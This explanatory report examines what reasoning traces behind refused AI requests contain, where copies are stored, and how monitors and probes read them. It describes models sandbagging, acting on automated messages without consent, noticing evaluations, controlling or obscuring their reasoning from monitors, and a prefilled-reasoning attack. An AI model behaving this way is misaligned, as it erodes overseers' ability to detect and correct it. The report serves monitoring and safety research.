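# Keeping, hiding or discarding the reasoning behind refused AI requests

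## What a refused request leaves behind

AI models such as Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini refuse some requests, including questions about how to culture a dangerous pathogen. A few years ago, a chat model's refusal left little beyond the request and the reply. Since 2024 the leading companies have moved to reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, even when they refuse. The reasoning behind a refusal can contain dangerous detail or private facts about the user, but it can also be the best available evidence of why the model refused. The company running the model therefore has to decide who sees the reasoning, where copies of it go and when to delete them.

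That company is the provider. Many of its customers are developers, who write software that sends requests to the model through an API (application programming interface). The person typing into that software is the user. Someone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose files are public, and runs it at home fills all three roles.

### Reasoning models and their traces

Models read and write text in tokens, chunks that average about four characters of English. An ordinary chat model begins its answer with the first token it produces. A reasoning model begins with a reasoning trace, also called its chain of thought, and writes the answer afterwards. (Newer models can also go back to reasoning partway through a job, for instance after running a search.)

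Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers, shows a model finding the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The model works through three lines of division and gets 21 before writing an explanation for the user. On harder problems, it restates the question, tries an approach, checks it and drops it if it fails. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a model's reasoning can run from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands, and the developer pays for all of it as output, even though OpenAI does not release the text.

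The reasoning trace a model writes can affect whether it refuses. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) collected 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts, had each of four open-weight reasoning models write five separate traces per prompt, and then drew five answers from each trace. They scored every answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance). For many prompts, the answers varied a good deal across traces but much less when drawn from the same trace, which would not happen if the models had made their decision before reasoning. With GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the trace almost fully determined the outcome.

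Sometimes a single sentence at the start of a trace determined whether a model refused. For a prompt about identity theft, the researchers made one small model start its trace by remarking that someone was asking it how to commit the crime, and it refused all 15 times. When they made it start by trying to figure out how someone might commit the crime, it complied almost every time, with an average score of 0.98. They chose that prompt because the model could easily go either way on it. Plenty of other prompts drew a refusal whatever the trace contained, so the result does not apply to every refusal. But it does mean that a provider who discards a trace may be discarding part of the cause of the refusal.

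### Where a request can be refused

How much text a refusal leaves depends mostly on when it happens. A model can refuse a request itself, or a filter can block it. The filter uses a safety classifier, a model that scores requests, reasoning or answers for signs of prohibited use.

A filter can stop a request before the model does any reasoning, based on a classifier's score. In Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the sample response for such a case has no content, only a policy category ("cyber") and a count of 412 input tokens and zero output tokens. Anthropic counts reasoning as output, so zero output tokens means there is no reasoning trace. The request and the category still exist. A request that fails a technical or copyright check can come back as an error code, which also leaves no reasoning trace.

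When a model reasons first and then chooses to refuse, it leaves a complete reasoning trace, which can contain harmful details that the answer withholds. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows a model describing concealment methods in its reasoning before refusing to explain how to hide mace from airport security.

Refusals by the model itself are also the hardest to find later. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a filter's refusal carries a machine-readable marker, while a refusal by the model arrives as ordinary text. A provider with a rule like "delete the reasoning behind every refusal" will miss all the model's refusals if it searches only for the marker. It would need another way to recognize them, such as having a second model read the answers.

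A filter may cut the model off after it has reasoned and started to reply. This usually leaves a reasoning trace and a fragment of an answer, and the developer may already have received pieces of both, because many applications stream text as the model produces it. Anthropic tells developers to treat the fragment as incomplete and discard it. It also offers a fallback, in which a second model takes over the refused request. With streaming on, the first model's reasoning blocks stay in the response, and the developer is supposed to leave them out of the next request, though this doesn't remove them from the developer's own logs. With streaming off, the API omits the first model's partial output, though the token count still shows that it existed. Whether a refusal leaves reasoning on a developer's servers can therefore depend on the streaming setting, which the developer probably chose for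 speed.

None of this shows that the user meant harm. Anthropic warns that ordinary cybersecurity and life sciences work can set off its classifiers. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* gives the same warning for filters aimed only at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A provider's handling of refused requests therefore also affects some chemists and security engineers doing legitimate work.

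### The copies

"The trace" can refer to more than one document, stored in more than one place. The raw trace is the text exactly as the model wrote it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all withhold it from developers who use their APIs and offer two substitutes.

One record a refused request can leave behind is a reasoning summary, a shorter account of the model's reasoning for people to read. At Anthropic, a different model writes the summary, and developers using the company's recent models have to ask for it. OpenAI and Google also leave summaries off by default.

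The other is an encrypted reasoning block, an unreadable copy that the developer's software stores and sends back with the next request so that the model can continue its reasoning. Anthropic puts an encrypted copy of the full reasoning in a field called the signature, which its servers decrypt when the developer sends it back. When Anthropic redacts part of the reasoning for safety, the developer gets a block with only encrypted content and has to send that back too. In Google's *Gemini thinking*, every reasoning step carries such a signature, with or without a summary.

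Add the records that a provider makes for its own purposes, and a single refusal can leave up to seven things behind.

| Copy | What it contains | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Raw trace | The reasoning, word for word | The provider, or whoever runs an open-weight model |
| Encrypted reasoning block | The reasoning in a form only the provider can read | The developer, or the provider if it manages the conversation |
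| Reasoning summary | A shorter account, usually by a second model | The developer, and the user if the software displays it |
| Classifier score | A number or category for suspected misuse | The provider; the developer may get the category |
| Reviewer's notes | A person's conclusions, perhaps with quoted lines | The provider's safety staff |
| Training copy | The trace, or an edited version, in a dataset | The provider's research teams |
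| Backup | A snapshot of any store above | The provider or its cloud host |

Few refusals leave all seven items on the list. A request that the filter blocks before it reaches the model might leave only a score. Reviewer's notes exist only if somebody reviewed the exchange, which normally happens after a classifier has flagged it as a likely breach of the provider's rules. Whether a copy is kept for training depends on the customer. OpenAI does not train on business or API data unless the customer opts in, while people using ChatGPT can turn training off or use a temporary chat.

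Deleting one copy of the reasoning doesn't delete the others. If the provider erases the raw trace from its logs, the developer still has the encrypted block, and the provider can recover the reasoning from that block as long as it has the key. If the developer erases the block, the trace remains in the provider's logs. If a reviewer has pasted two lines of the trace into a case file, cleaning up the logs won't remove them. Deleting a training copy doesn't change a model that has already learned from it.

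A company can apply different rules to each store of data. OpenAI distinguishes abuse-monitoring logs, which it uses to enforce its policies, from application state, which it saves so that features work. If a developer tells the main API not to store a response, the abuse-monitoring logs still record the exchange by default. A cache on the processing hardware may also hold encrypted data derived from the prompt for up to a day. OpenAI lists prompts, responses and classifier outputs as examples of what the abuse logs may contain, but doesn't mention reasoning traces, so an outsider can't tell from that description whether the logs include the raw trace.

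When an AI company promises to store nothing, the customer may still keep a copy of the model's reasoning. Under zero data retention, a contract term that some business customers get, OpenAI does not store their requests and responses after processing them. The model still needs its earlier reasoning to continue a long task, so OpenAI has these customers request the reasoning in encrypted blocks, store the blocks, and send them back each time. At Google, either the company's servers or the developer can manage the conversation and its reasoning blocks. Developers who manage it themselves must resend every block unaltered. Anyone asking whether a trace has been deleted should probably first ask where the conversation was stored.

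### Hiding, keeping and discarding

A provider can hide the reasoning behind a refusal from the user and still keep it in storage. Discarding the reasoning ends that storage, whether after a second or after years.

A company can hide a trace from users and still store it. Anthropic never returns raw traces through its API, and in August 2026 it was requiring business customers of its most capable models to accept 30 days of data retention. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes the company calling this "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests". Anthropic later softened the rule for some enterprise customers. The rule covers customer data in general, so it doesn't show how long Anthropic keeps raw traces.

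A trace can also be shown and then deleted. Someone running an open-weight model at home can read the full reasoning, dangerous parts included, and close the window without saving anything. Deletion doesn't undo what the person has already read or photographed, so a strict deletion schedule won't help a provider worried about hazardous detail reaching users. If the concern is a user's medical history stored in a log, hiding the text from the user doesn't help either.

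Software can also read the text once and then discard it. A monitor, which is a person or model that reads traces and actions to detect misuse or misbehavior, can check the text before anything reaches long-term storage. OpenAI's safety systems for zero-retention customers work roughly this way on requests and responses, evaluating each interaction by itself. This approach can miss attacks that only show up across several conversations. For example, a user might ask about flaws in a company's software in one conversation and about which security tools would notice an intruder in a later one.

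To catch those, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a system called Private Safety Processing. Automated checks look across related interactions and send OpenAI only the category and severity of the suspected activity, while OpenAI's staff get no access to the content. This comparison requires earlier conversations to be stored, either on infrastructure the customer controls or on OpenAI's servers under keys that only the customer has. In the first arrangement, OpenAI has discarded the text but the customer has kept it, so calling the text "discarded" is unclear without saying by whom.

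A provider can also discard the text and keep a fact about it. When a refused conversation moves to a fallback model, Anthropic keeps a record of the switch for about an hour by storing the fallback model's name and a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the conversation. It does not store the messages for this purpose. A provider can likewise keep a classifier score after deleting the trace, but without the text, the score is hard to check when a user thinks the classifier got it wrong.

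Discarding the reasoning is also harder to reverse than keeping or hiding it. A provider can later show reasoning it has hidden or delete reasoning it has kept. Once it has deleted every copy, it can run the same request again, but the model will probably write different reasoning.

### An invented provider

A hypothetical provider that handles 10 million requests a day and refuses 0.5% of them makes 50,000 refusals a day. This example assumes that each refusal has a trace of about 1,500 tokens, or roughly 6 kilobytes of text. All of these figures are illustrative. A trace of 1,500 tokens is toward the short end of the range that OpenAI gives, and giving every refusal a trace is a simplification, since requests that a filter blocks before they reach the model have none.

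The raw traces come to about 300 megabytes a day, or 110 gigabytes a year, which would fit on an ordinary phone. Adding an encrypted block and a backup, each at full size, would bring the total to just under a gigabyte a day.

A careful person needs about five minutes to read a 1,500-token trace, which is about 1,100 words. Reading a day's 50,000 traces would take more than 4,000 hours, so the provider would need over 500 people reading eight hours a day to keep up. Storage costs so little that the provider has almost no financial reason to discard any traces, but software will have to do nearly all of the reading.

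## What the reasoning behind a refusal contains

Some of the hypothetical provider's 50,000 daily refusals would have dangerous instructions in their reasoning, and others would have little more than a restated question and a rule. When researchers send harmful prompts to small open-weight models, between zero and about a quarter of the responses pair unsafe reasoning with a safe answer, depending on the model and on what the researchers count as unsafe.

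### Safe answers after unsafe reasoning

*Beyond Safe Answers* (Yun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct measurement. It tested a 7-billion-parameter model that the Chinese company DeepSeek made by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs or reasoning of another (here, the much larger DeepSeek-R1). The prompts came from StrongREJECT and JBB-Behaviors, two public collections of harmful requests. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judged the reasoning and the answer in each response separately. The reasoning was unsafe but the answer was safe in 25.2% of responses on StrongREJECT and 15.0% on JBB-Behaviors.

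Those are shares of all responses, including the many where the model complied. On StrongREJECT, 52.1% of responses had unsafe reasoning and an unsafe answer, 25.2% had unsafe reasoning and a safe answer, 1.3% had safe reasoning and an unsafe answer, and 21.4% were safe in both parts. So 46.6% of the answers were safe, and more than half of those followed unsafe reasoning. That proportion is probably more useful for deciding what to do with refusals, although a safe answer isn't always a refusal, since a model sometimes steers the user toward something harmless.

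The judge also makes mistakes. Yun and colleagues had five people label 100 responses from a similar model, and GPT-4o matched the human labels on 90% of answers but 85% of traces. All six automated judges they tried did worse on traces than on answers, and one fell from 87% to 63%. Given GPT-4o's error rate on traces, the 25.2% could be several points off in either direction.

By 2025, researchers had already found that reasoning models' thinking was safe less often than their final answers, according to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026). Much of that early work assessed DeepSeek-R1, which came out in January 2025. R1 is now old, but researchers still use the small models distilled from it.

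### Two larger benchmarks

TRACE, an August 2026 benchmark from Wu and colleagues, has 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese, taken from a collection of harmful requests and from real conversations with chatbots. Of these prompts, 57% are unsafe. Four open-weight models answered them: Qwen3-8B, Gemma-4-E4B, and a copy of each edited to suppress refusals. After dropping incomplete outputs, the researchers had 5,000 sets of prompt, reasoning trace and answer. Three larger models voted on whether each part was safe and had to quote the words that justified their vote. When none of the quotations on the winning side matched the text, people judged the part themselves.

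The vote found 46% of traces and 45% of answers unsafe. These similar totals don't establish that the reasoning was hardly worse than the answers, because they don't show which traces went with which answers. Wu and colleagues don't report how often an unsafe trace came with a safe answer, and the totals are consistent with anywhere from 1% to 46% of responses. Even that rate would be weak evidence about a commercial product, since half the models had lost most of their ability to refuse.

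TRACE's "unsafe" label is also broad. It covers nine risk categories, including hate speech and reckless financial advice as well as crime and cybersecurity, so a trace labeled unsafe may contain nothing that would help anyone hurt people.

TRACE gives better evidence on whether software can find the unsafe traces. Wu and colleagues tested 18 guardrail models, safety classifiers that providers can put around another model. The classifiers' average F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 100, was 75.8 on prompts, 70.5 on answers and 66.3 on traces. The best classifier on traces missed 13.7% of the unsafe ones and flagged 15.8% of the safe ones. If half of the invented provider's 50,000 traces were unsafe, that classifier would miss about 3,400 of them a day and wrongly flag about 3,900 others.

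Finding the dangerous lines inside a trace is much harder. The passages that the same classifier pointed to scored 14.9 out of 100 for overlap with the labeled evidence. A provider could use such a tool to sort whole traces, but shouldn't rely on it to remove only the dangerous sentences. Users can also defeat the sorting. When prompts were written in a cipher or another encoding, the classifier's F1 score on traces dropped from 84 to 39.

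For prompts with images, the main benchmark is the one that Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *GuardTrace-VL*, built to train and test a detector. Its test set has 2,000 examples from six models, three of them closed. Three vision models voted on each example, and three human experts then checked all of them. The labels have three levels:

- Harmful means detailed guidance for doing harm (796 examples).
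- Potentially harmful means a willingness to help without concrete steps, or harmless advice that someone could misuse (283 examples).
- Safe means a refusal or a reasonable alternative (921 examples).

These counts also don't show how often safe answers have unsafe reasoning behind them, because each label covers a whole exchange and the researchers chose examples to keep the levels roughly balanced.

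The benchmark shows why a trace can be hard to judge without the picture. In one example, the model works out in its reasoning how to get past the lock on an electrical distribution box, but its answer recommends calling a professional. A reader can't tell from the text alone that the box is restricted utility equipment. A provider that deletes the image and keeps the trace may therefore be unable to tell whether the trace is dangerous. A written description of the image restores most of that ability. On a set of prompts designed to get around safety training, the best text-only detector scored 88.9 with captions, compared with 92.4 for the detector that saw the images.

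### Reasoning that recognizes the harm

Another way to measure a trace is to check whether the model recognized the problem. Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, checked every sentence of a trace for this. They call a sentence safety-aware if the model recognizes the harmful intent in it and uses that recognition to refuse, stop or redirect. A sentence in which the model mentions the harm but carries on with the task doesn't count. A model labeled the sentences, and its labels matched human labels 95% of the time.

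A trace passes if it contains at least one safety-aware sentence, or if a second model judges the whole trace harmless. The researchers count a case of "deceptive safety alignment" when the trace passes but the answer is unsafe, or when the trace fails but the answer is safe. The metric shows only that the trace and the answer disagree, although its name suggests that the model is trying to deceive someone.

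The tests used five open-weight models, the 313 StrongREJECT prompts and 500 harmful prompts from another collection, SafeChain. They also included an attack in which the attacker writes the start of the model's reasoning and the model continues from there. All figures in the table are percentages of responses.

| Model | Safe answers, StrongREJECT | Mismatch, StrongREJECT | Mismatch, SafeChain | Mismatch, StrongREJECT under attack |
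|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-8B | 99.4 | 5.8 | 20.8 | 37.4 |
| DeepSeek distilled, Llama 8B | 53.0 | 23.6 | 22.4 | 28.8 |
| DeepSeek distilled, Qwen3 8B | 99.4 | 2.6 | 15.0 | 33.2 |
| DeepSeek distilled, Qwen2 14B | 61.0 | 26.2 | 20.2 | 25.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 100.0 | 0.0 | 5.8 | 1.6 |

The mismatch figures count disagreement in both directions, so they don't measure how often dangerous reasoning sits behind a refusal. On StrongREJECT, 65.8% of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2 model's traces contained a safety-aware sentence, but only 61.0% of its answers were safe. Since more traces than answers passed, most of its mismatches must be cases where the reasoning recognized the harm and the answer was harmful anyway. At most about 11% of its responses could have had failing reasoning and a safe answer, well below the 26.2% mismatch rate in the table. By contrast, almost all of Gemma4-8B's answers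 were safe, so failing reasoning before a safe answer must account for at least 5.1 of its 5.8 percentage points of mismatch.

The test is also lenient if the worry is hazardous text. A trace could describe a method for twenty sentences and still pass if it concluded that the model must refuse. *ReasoningGuard* (2025) reports that models can also do the opposite, identifying malicious intent while still restating the request and then writing harmful steps later, often in the middle of harmless text. So GPT-OSS-20B's zero on StrongREJECT means that its reasoning and answers agreed, not that every trace would be fine to publish.

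The attack results matter for providers that check only the answers. When the attack put someone else's words at the start of Gemma4-8B's reasoning, the model's mismatch rate rose from 5.8% to 37.4%, but 97.4% of its answers were still safe, so a filter on the answers would have flagged almost nothing. Mismatches rose in nine of the ten comparisons between ordinary prompting and the attack.

*HarmThoughts* (2026) labels each sentence of a reasoning trace by its role in moving toward or away from harmful compliance. Its traces come from models that complied with harmful requests, so it doesn't measure how often such sentences appear in refusals. A provider that wants more detail than a pass or fail could try the same labeling on its own refusals.

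### Why closed models are mostly missing

All the rates above come from open-weight models with 20 billion parameters or fewer. Outsiders can't repeat the measurements on Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini without the raw traces. Xiang and colleagues included GPT-5-mini in their test set, but they probably collected a reasoning summary from it rather than the raw trace. They used only open models for their training data because, they explain, closed models' safety training and filters kept them from collecting varied traces in large numbers.

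Claude 3.7 Sonnet was an exception in early 2025. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* announced that users would be able to see the model's reasoning, but left open the possibility of changing this for later models, which Anthropic has since done.

GPT-OSS-20B is probably the best available stand-in for a closed model. OpenAI trained it with techniques from the same family as those behind its closed model o3, including deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. It had the lowest mismatch rates of Zhou and colleagues' five models, which gives some reason to expect cleaner refusals from OpenAI's closed models than from the DeepSeek ones. This is only limited evidence, though, because GPT-OSS-20B is small, and a model that knows more chemistry can write more dangerous chemistry when its reasoning goes wrong. The companies can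 read their own models' raw traces, so they could settle the question by running the same prompts and publishing the mismatch rate.

### Where the model decides to refuse

Experiments by Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that the decision to refuse comes at different points in different models' traces, so a provider may not be able to capture it by keeping the same part of every trace and deleting the rest.

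Their main measure is the spread (standard deviation) of the compliance scores, which they compared across all of a prompt's answers and among answers that share a trace. For the two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, fixing the trace cut the average spread roughly in half, from 0.212 to 0.108 for one and from 0.230 to 0.118 for the other. For Qwen3-8B it fell from 0.105 to 0.065, and for GPT-OSS-20B from 0.045 to 0.003. A distilled model can therefore finish the same reasoning and then either refuse or comply, so even a complete trace doesn't fully explain its refusal.

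The researchers then tested when in a trace the outcome was decided. For two of the models, they took 32 prompts where different traces had led to opposite outcomes, cut each trace after every sentence, and had the model finish it ten times from each cut. In the distilled Llama model, the first few sentences usually determined the outcome, and often the first one did, whereas in GPT-OSS-20B the outcome was determined gradually over the whole trace.

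As in the identity theft example, opening sentences that led to refusal tended to describe a user asking for something, while those that led to compliance tended to take on the task as the model's own, though there were exceptions. With a prompt about a hoax website, the Llama model refused in all 15 runs when its reasoning began by noting that the user was asking for one. When it began by saying that it needed to create the site, its average compliance score was 0.60. The other DeepSeek-distilled model scored 0.00 with the first opening and 1.00 with the second. The pattern may come from DeepSeek-R1, which both models learned from, but the researchers didn't test R1 itself.

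*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) examines the same question using the model's internal numerical state at each point in the reasoning. It measures how easily traces that end in refusal can be distinguished from traces that end in compliance. The two groups are easy to separate at the first token, harder through the middle, and easier again toward the end. This is consistent with an early tendency toward one outcome that weakens midway and becomes firm near the end.

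Zhou and colleagues also found that their models' internal states separated harmful prompts from harmless ones more clearly just before the answer than just before the reasoning. They suspect the cause is training, which usually rewards a safe answer and ignores the reasoning. Laboratories often ignore the reasoning on purpose, because training it to look clean can teach a model to hide what it is doing.

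Providers that keep only the opening of each trace risk losing important evidence, depending on the model. With a distilled model, the opening might preserve most of the evidence and leave out much of the hazardous detail, which tends to come later. With a model like GPT-OSS-20B, keeping only the opening would discard much of the reasoning that produced the refusal.

### Five kinds of content

A refusal's trace can mix several kinds of material, and a rule that suits one of them can do damage to another.

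Providers worry most about hazardous detail. The levels in GuardTrace-VL separate concrete steps from mere willingness to help. Every copy of the concrete steps needs tight access controls. Text that shows willingness without steps points to a problem with the model's behavior, but it could go in an ordinary log. A safety team may still want to read the steps before deleting them, since they show what the model could have given away if it had complied.

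Personal data gets into a trace mostly because models begin by restating the request. If the user typed a name or a diagnosis, the trace probably has a second copy of it. It may also belong to someone who never used the product. One of Yamaguchi and colleagues' prompts asked for insults to post about a classmate, and several of the opening sentences repeated the classmate's first name. Changing the wording of that opening could also flip the model between refusing and complying. Deleting the sentence would therefore remove the private detail and the evidence together, so it would be better to replace the name and keep the sentence. (Leaks of private data from stored traces are a separate problem.)

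In policy reasoning, the model works out which rule applies. When someone asked GPT-OSS-20B about equipping an illegal drug laboratory, the model identified the request in its trace, matched it to a rule about illicit behavior and concluded that it must refuse. The trace was a few lines long and contained no hazardous detail. According to xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), when Grok 4's instructions include a refusal policy, it reasons explicitly about the policy and refuses harmful requests far more often and more precisely. This reasoning is worth keeping because a reviewer can use it to see whether the model applied the wrong rule to, say, a chemist's ordinary question. Showing it to users is riskier because someone looking for gaps in the rules could learn from the wording.

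Guesses about the user's intent need careful handling. Two of Yamaguchi and colleagues' examples contain such guesses. Qwen3-8B's reasoning suggested that a person asking about restricted laboratory supplies might be a researcher, and the reasoning from a copy of GPT-OSS-20B with its refusals suppressed suggested that the user might be a scientist or an entrepreneur. Both models then helped at least partly. When a model refuses, it may well have guessed that the user is planning a crime, usually with only the conversation as evidence. If a reviewer copies that guess into a case file, the next reader may mistake it for a finding. A provider that keeps such guesses should label them as the model's speculation and store them apart from what the user wrote.

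Remarks about being tested are useful mainly to the people who study the model. If a trace includes a remark that the request looks like a safety evaluation, the refusal that follows is weaker evidence of how the model would treat a real criminal, because the model may behave differently when it thinks nobody is checking. Zhou and colleagues describe earlier work that measured this difference by comparing how often a model complied with harmful requests when it believed it was being monitored and when it believed it was not. These remarks rarely need to include private facts or dangerous instructions, so keeping them carries little risk. A provider that deletes every flagged trace whole will lose them unless it copies them out first.

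## Monitoring the traces for misuse and misbehavior

A provider can read the reasoning behind refusals both to find dangerous users and to check on its own model. The case for reading it is stronger for checking on the model. A user's request usually shows what the user wanted, so the reasoning adds little. But when a model refuses for a bad reason, its answer may be a single polite sentence, and the reasoning trace may be the only evidence of what went wrong. Monitors used reasoning traces effectively in 2025, but in 2026 both OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported that newer models were becoming harder to monitor.

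### Looking for dangerous users

When someone asks how to culture a pathogen and the model refuses, the request already contains the topic, the level of detail and any purpose the user gave. The trace mostly adds the model's interpretation of the request, which isn't independent evidence. It may still help when a request is long or indirect, because the model may have worked out how the parts fit together before it refused.

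OpenAI divides its monitoring similarly. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model it released in September, describes one monitor for misuse and another for misalignment, which here means acting outside what the user intended. The misuse monitor scans prompts and the model's output, but the system card doesn't specify whether that output includes the trace. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model decides which responses to block. The misalignment monitor reads both the trace and the model's actions.

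Serious cases are rare, so most of what a misuse monitor flags will be false alarms. Suppose that 100 of the invented provider's 50,000 daily refusals come from people seriously trying to cause harm. A classifier that sees only the requests catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the other 49,900 refusals. Suppose also that adding the trace cuts the false alarm rate to 0.3%. These rates are assumptions chosen to show the arithmetic.

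| Per day | Request only | Request and trace |
|---|---|---|
| Serious cases flagged | 80 | 80 |
| Harmless cases flagged | 499 | 150 |
| Precision (share of flags that are correct) | 14% | 35% |
| Staff time at five minutes a case | 48 hours | 19 hours |

Using the trace would cut the staff's reading by more than half. But nearly two-thirds of the flagged cases would still be harmless, and the classifier would miss 20 serious ones a day. If only 10 refusals a day were serious, about 2% of flagged cases would be serious without the trace and 5% with it. A provider that automatically banned every flagged user would mostly ban harmless people.

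It isn't yet clear whether traces cut false alarms this much, and the benchmark results so far aren't encouraging. The best trace classifier in the TRACE tests had a 15.8% false alarm rate, which would give the provider about 7,900 false alarms a day and a precision of about 1%. TRACE counted much milder material as unsafe, so a classifier built for serious misuse could do far better. A provider can test this by running its classifier on the same refusals with and without the traces and comparing the false alarms at the same detection rate.

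### What a short refusal hides

A model might refuse a chemist's ordinary question because it applied the wrong rule or because it treated the question as part of a safety test. A one-line refusal reads the same in both cases, but a reviewer with the trace has some chance of identifying the cause and knowing what to fix.

A refusal can also hide what a model is able to do. OpenAI tests its models for dangerous knowledge with 60 multiple-choice questions about the hands-on laboratory skills involved in making biological threats, and it uses 80% as a warning level. GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, or 90% if every refusal and deliberately incomplete answer counts as correct. Whether the model is above the warning level therefore depends on what it would have answered in those cases. If it worked toward an answer before refusing, the trace could help show what that answer was.

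The problem is worse if a model does badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI points out that a monitor with access only to a model's actions would have trouble telling sandbagging from a real lack of ability.

AISI put GPT-6 Astra through a simulated cybersecurity exercise. The model often tried to ask the user for permission before taking certain steps, but it sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages. In some of these cases, the raw trace showed that the model had recognized the message as automated. Someone who saw only the actions might conclude that it had mistaken the message for consent.

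Traces also help evaluators decide how far to trust a model's good behavior. Apollo Research, an AI safety group, found that GPT-6 Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41% of samples at one of its higher reasoning settings. Partly for that reason, Apollo treated the model's low rate of misbehavior as weak evidence about its alignment. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a test in which a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96% of cases, that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

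### How much monitors gain from reading the reasoning

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (July 2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues argued that companies should invest in reading models' reasoning for signs of an intent to misbehave. They expected monitors to miss some cases and warned that the way companies develop models could weaken the method.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) tested the idea that December, with 13 evaluations in 24 environments. Monitorability is how well a monitor can detect a model's relevant behavior from its reasoning trace. (AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) uses the word more broadly, to cover evidence from actions and outputs too.) OpenAI used three kinds of evaluation:

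- Researchers make a controlled change, such as adding a hint to a problem, and test whether a monitor can tell that it affected the answer.
- The model solves a problem that has only a few possible solutions, and the monitor identifies the steps it took.
- The monitor predicts something that the researchers can check separately, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task.

The score is the share of real cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of other cases it correctly clears, so a monitor that flags everything scores zero.

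In almost every setting, monitors did substantially better with the traces than with actions and answers alone. Longer traces made models easier to monitor. More capable monitors and monitors that spent more time reasoning also did better. One exception was a test of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, where models were very hard to monitor.

OpenAI's list of tested behaviors includes sycophancy, bias, sandbagging and cheating but not mistaken refusals, so the results apply to refusals only by analogy. But the first kind of evaluation would be easy to adapt to refusals. A provider could send the same chemistry question with and without a job title, find the cases where the title changed the outcome, and test whether a monitor can spot the reason in the trace.

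The evaluations also suggest that a provider can make monitoring easier by running a smaller model that reasons for longer instead of a large model that reasons little. OpenAI found that the smaller model could reach similar ability but would use more computing power.

Asking the model follow-up questions, such as whether it had done anything "sketchy", improved detection further. The model's new reasoning about the question helped the monitor more than its reply alone. These results are preliminary, but they matter for storage. The researchers kept the original prompt, trace and answer in the conversation when they asked, so a provider that has discarded the trace can't question the model about a refusal in the same way.

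### Predicting a harmful answer from inside the model

A monitor can use a model's internal numerical state instead of the words in the trace. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) trained probes, which are small classifiers that read this state, to predict from the prompt and the reasoning whether the answer would be harmful. They tested the probes on seven open-weight models with 4 to 32 billion parameters.

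The researchers measured how often each method ranked a random harmful case above a random harmless one, so 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. The best probes, trained on the models' own responses, scored between 93% and 97%. Other language models that read the traces as text scored between 66% and 88%. The comparison somewhat favors the probes, since the researchers had trained them for this task. Probes that read only the last token, instead of combining information from the whole trace, averaged just 72% because the internal signal swings widely from one token to the next.

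Probes did less well where the text was most misleading. In 3% to 12% of responses, depending on the model and the prompts, the trace looked safe but the answer was harmful. The probes caught only about 40% of those cases at a false alarm rate of 5%. They could also fail on unfamiliar prompts. The probe for one Gemma model scored 31% on a second collection of prompts, worse than guessing. Another classifier, which used changes in the probe's score during the trace, scored 93% after training on examples from that collection.

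Providers would probably find a probe most useful for stopping a harmful answer before the user sees it, which turns the response into a refusal. OpenAI already runs a related system for higher-risk uses. Its classifiers monitor the model's internal state, pause the output if a harmful answer seems to be coming, and let it continue only if a second check clears it.

A probe is less useful for reviewing past refusals because it produces a score without an explanation. It also needs the model's internal state, which providers would normally have to recreate by running the stored text through the same model. A provider that wants to use better probes on old refusals therefore has to keep the model as well as the traces.

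### Models that can control their traces

Reading the text works best if models can't easily choose what their traces reveal. CoT-Control, a test suite from March 2026, measured this ability in 13 models, using more than 13,000 tasks. Each task pairs a problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as avoiding certain words or writing only in lowercase. A low score is reassuring, because a model that can't follow such instructions may also be unable to disguise its reasoning.

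OpenAI used the question-answering part of the suite to compare its recent models. For traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed the instruction 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra 60.9%. In a separate test by AISI, GPT-6 Astra complied 93% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 48%. Longer traces were harder to control. In one case, GPT-6 Astra was told to think about anything except the question. It wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and still answered correctly, so a monitor could not have told from the trace how it got the answer.

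GPT-6 Astra's control over its traces grew during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI is still investigating why, but is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the reasoning. An OpenAI experiment in March 2025 had shown that such pressure can teach a model to hide its intentions.

### The decline in 2026

GPT-6 Astra's traces also revealed less when nobody had asked the model to hide anything. In OpenAI's monitorability evaluations, monitors that read only the trace did worse with GPT-6 Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol at most trace lengths, mostly because GPT-6 Astra wrote shorter traces and sometimes left them empty. The gap largely closed when GPT-6 Astra reasoned at length. It remained on some health questions because the model explained its answer in the trace as if it had reached it independently, when the researchers'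 change to the prompt had influenced it.

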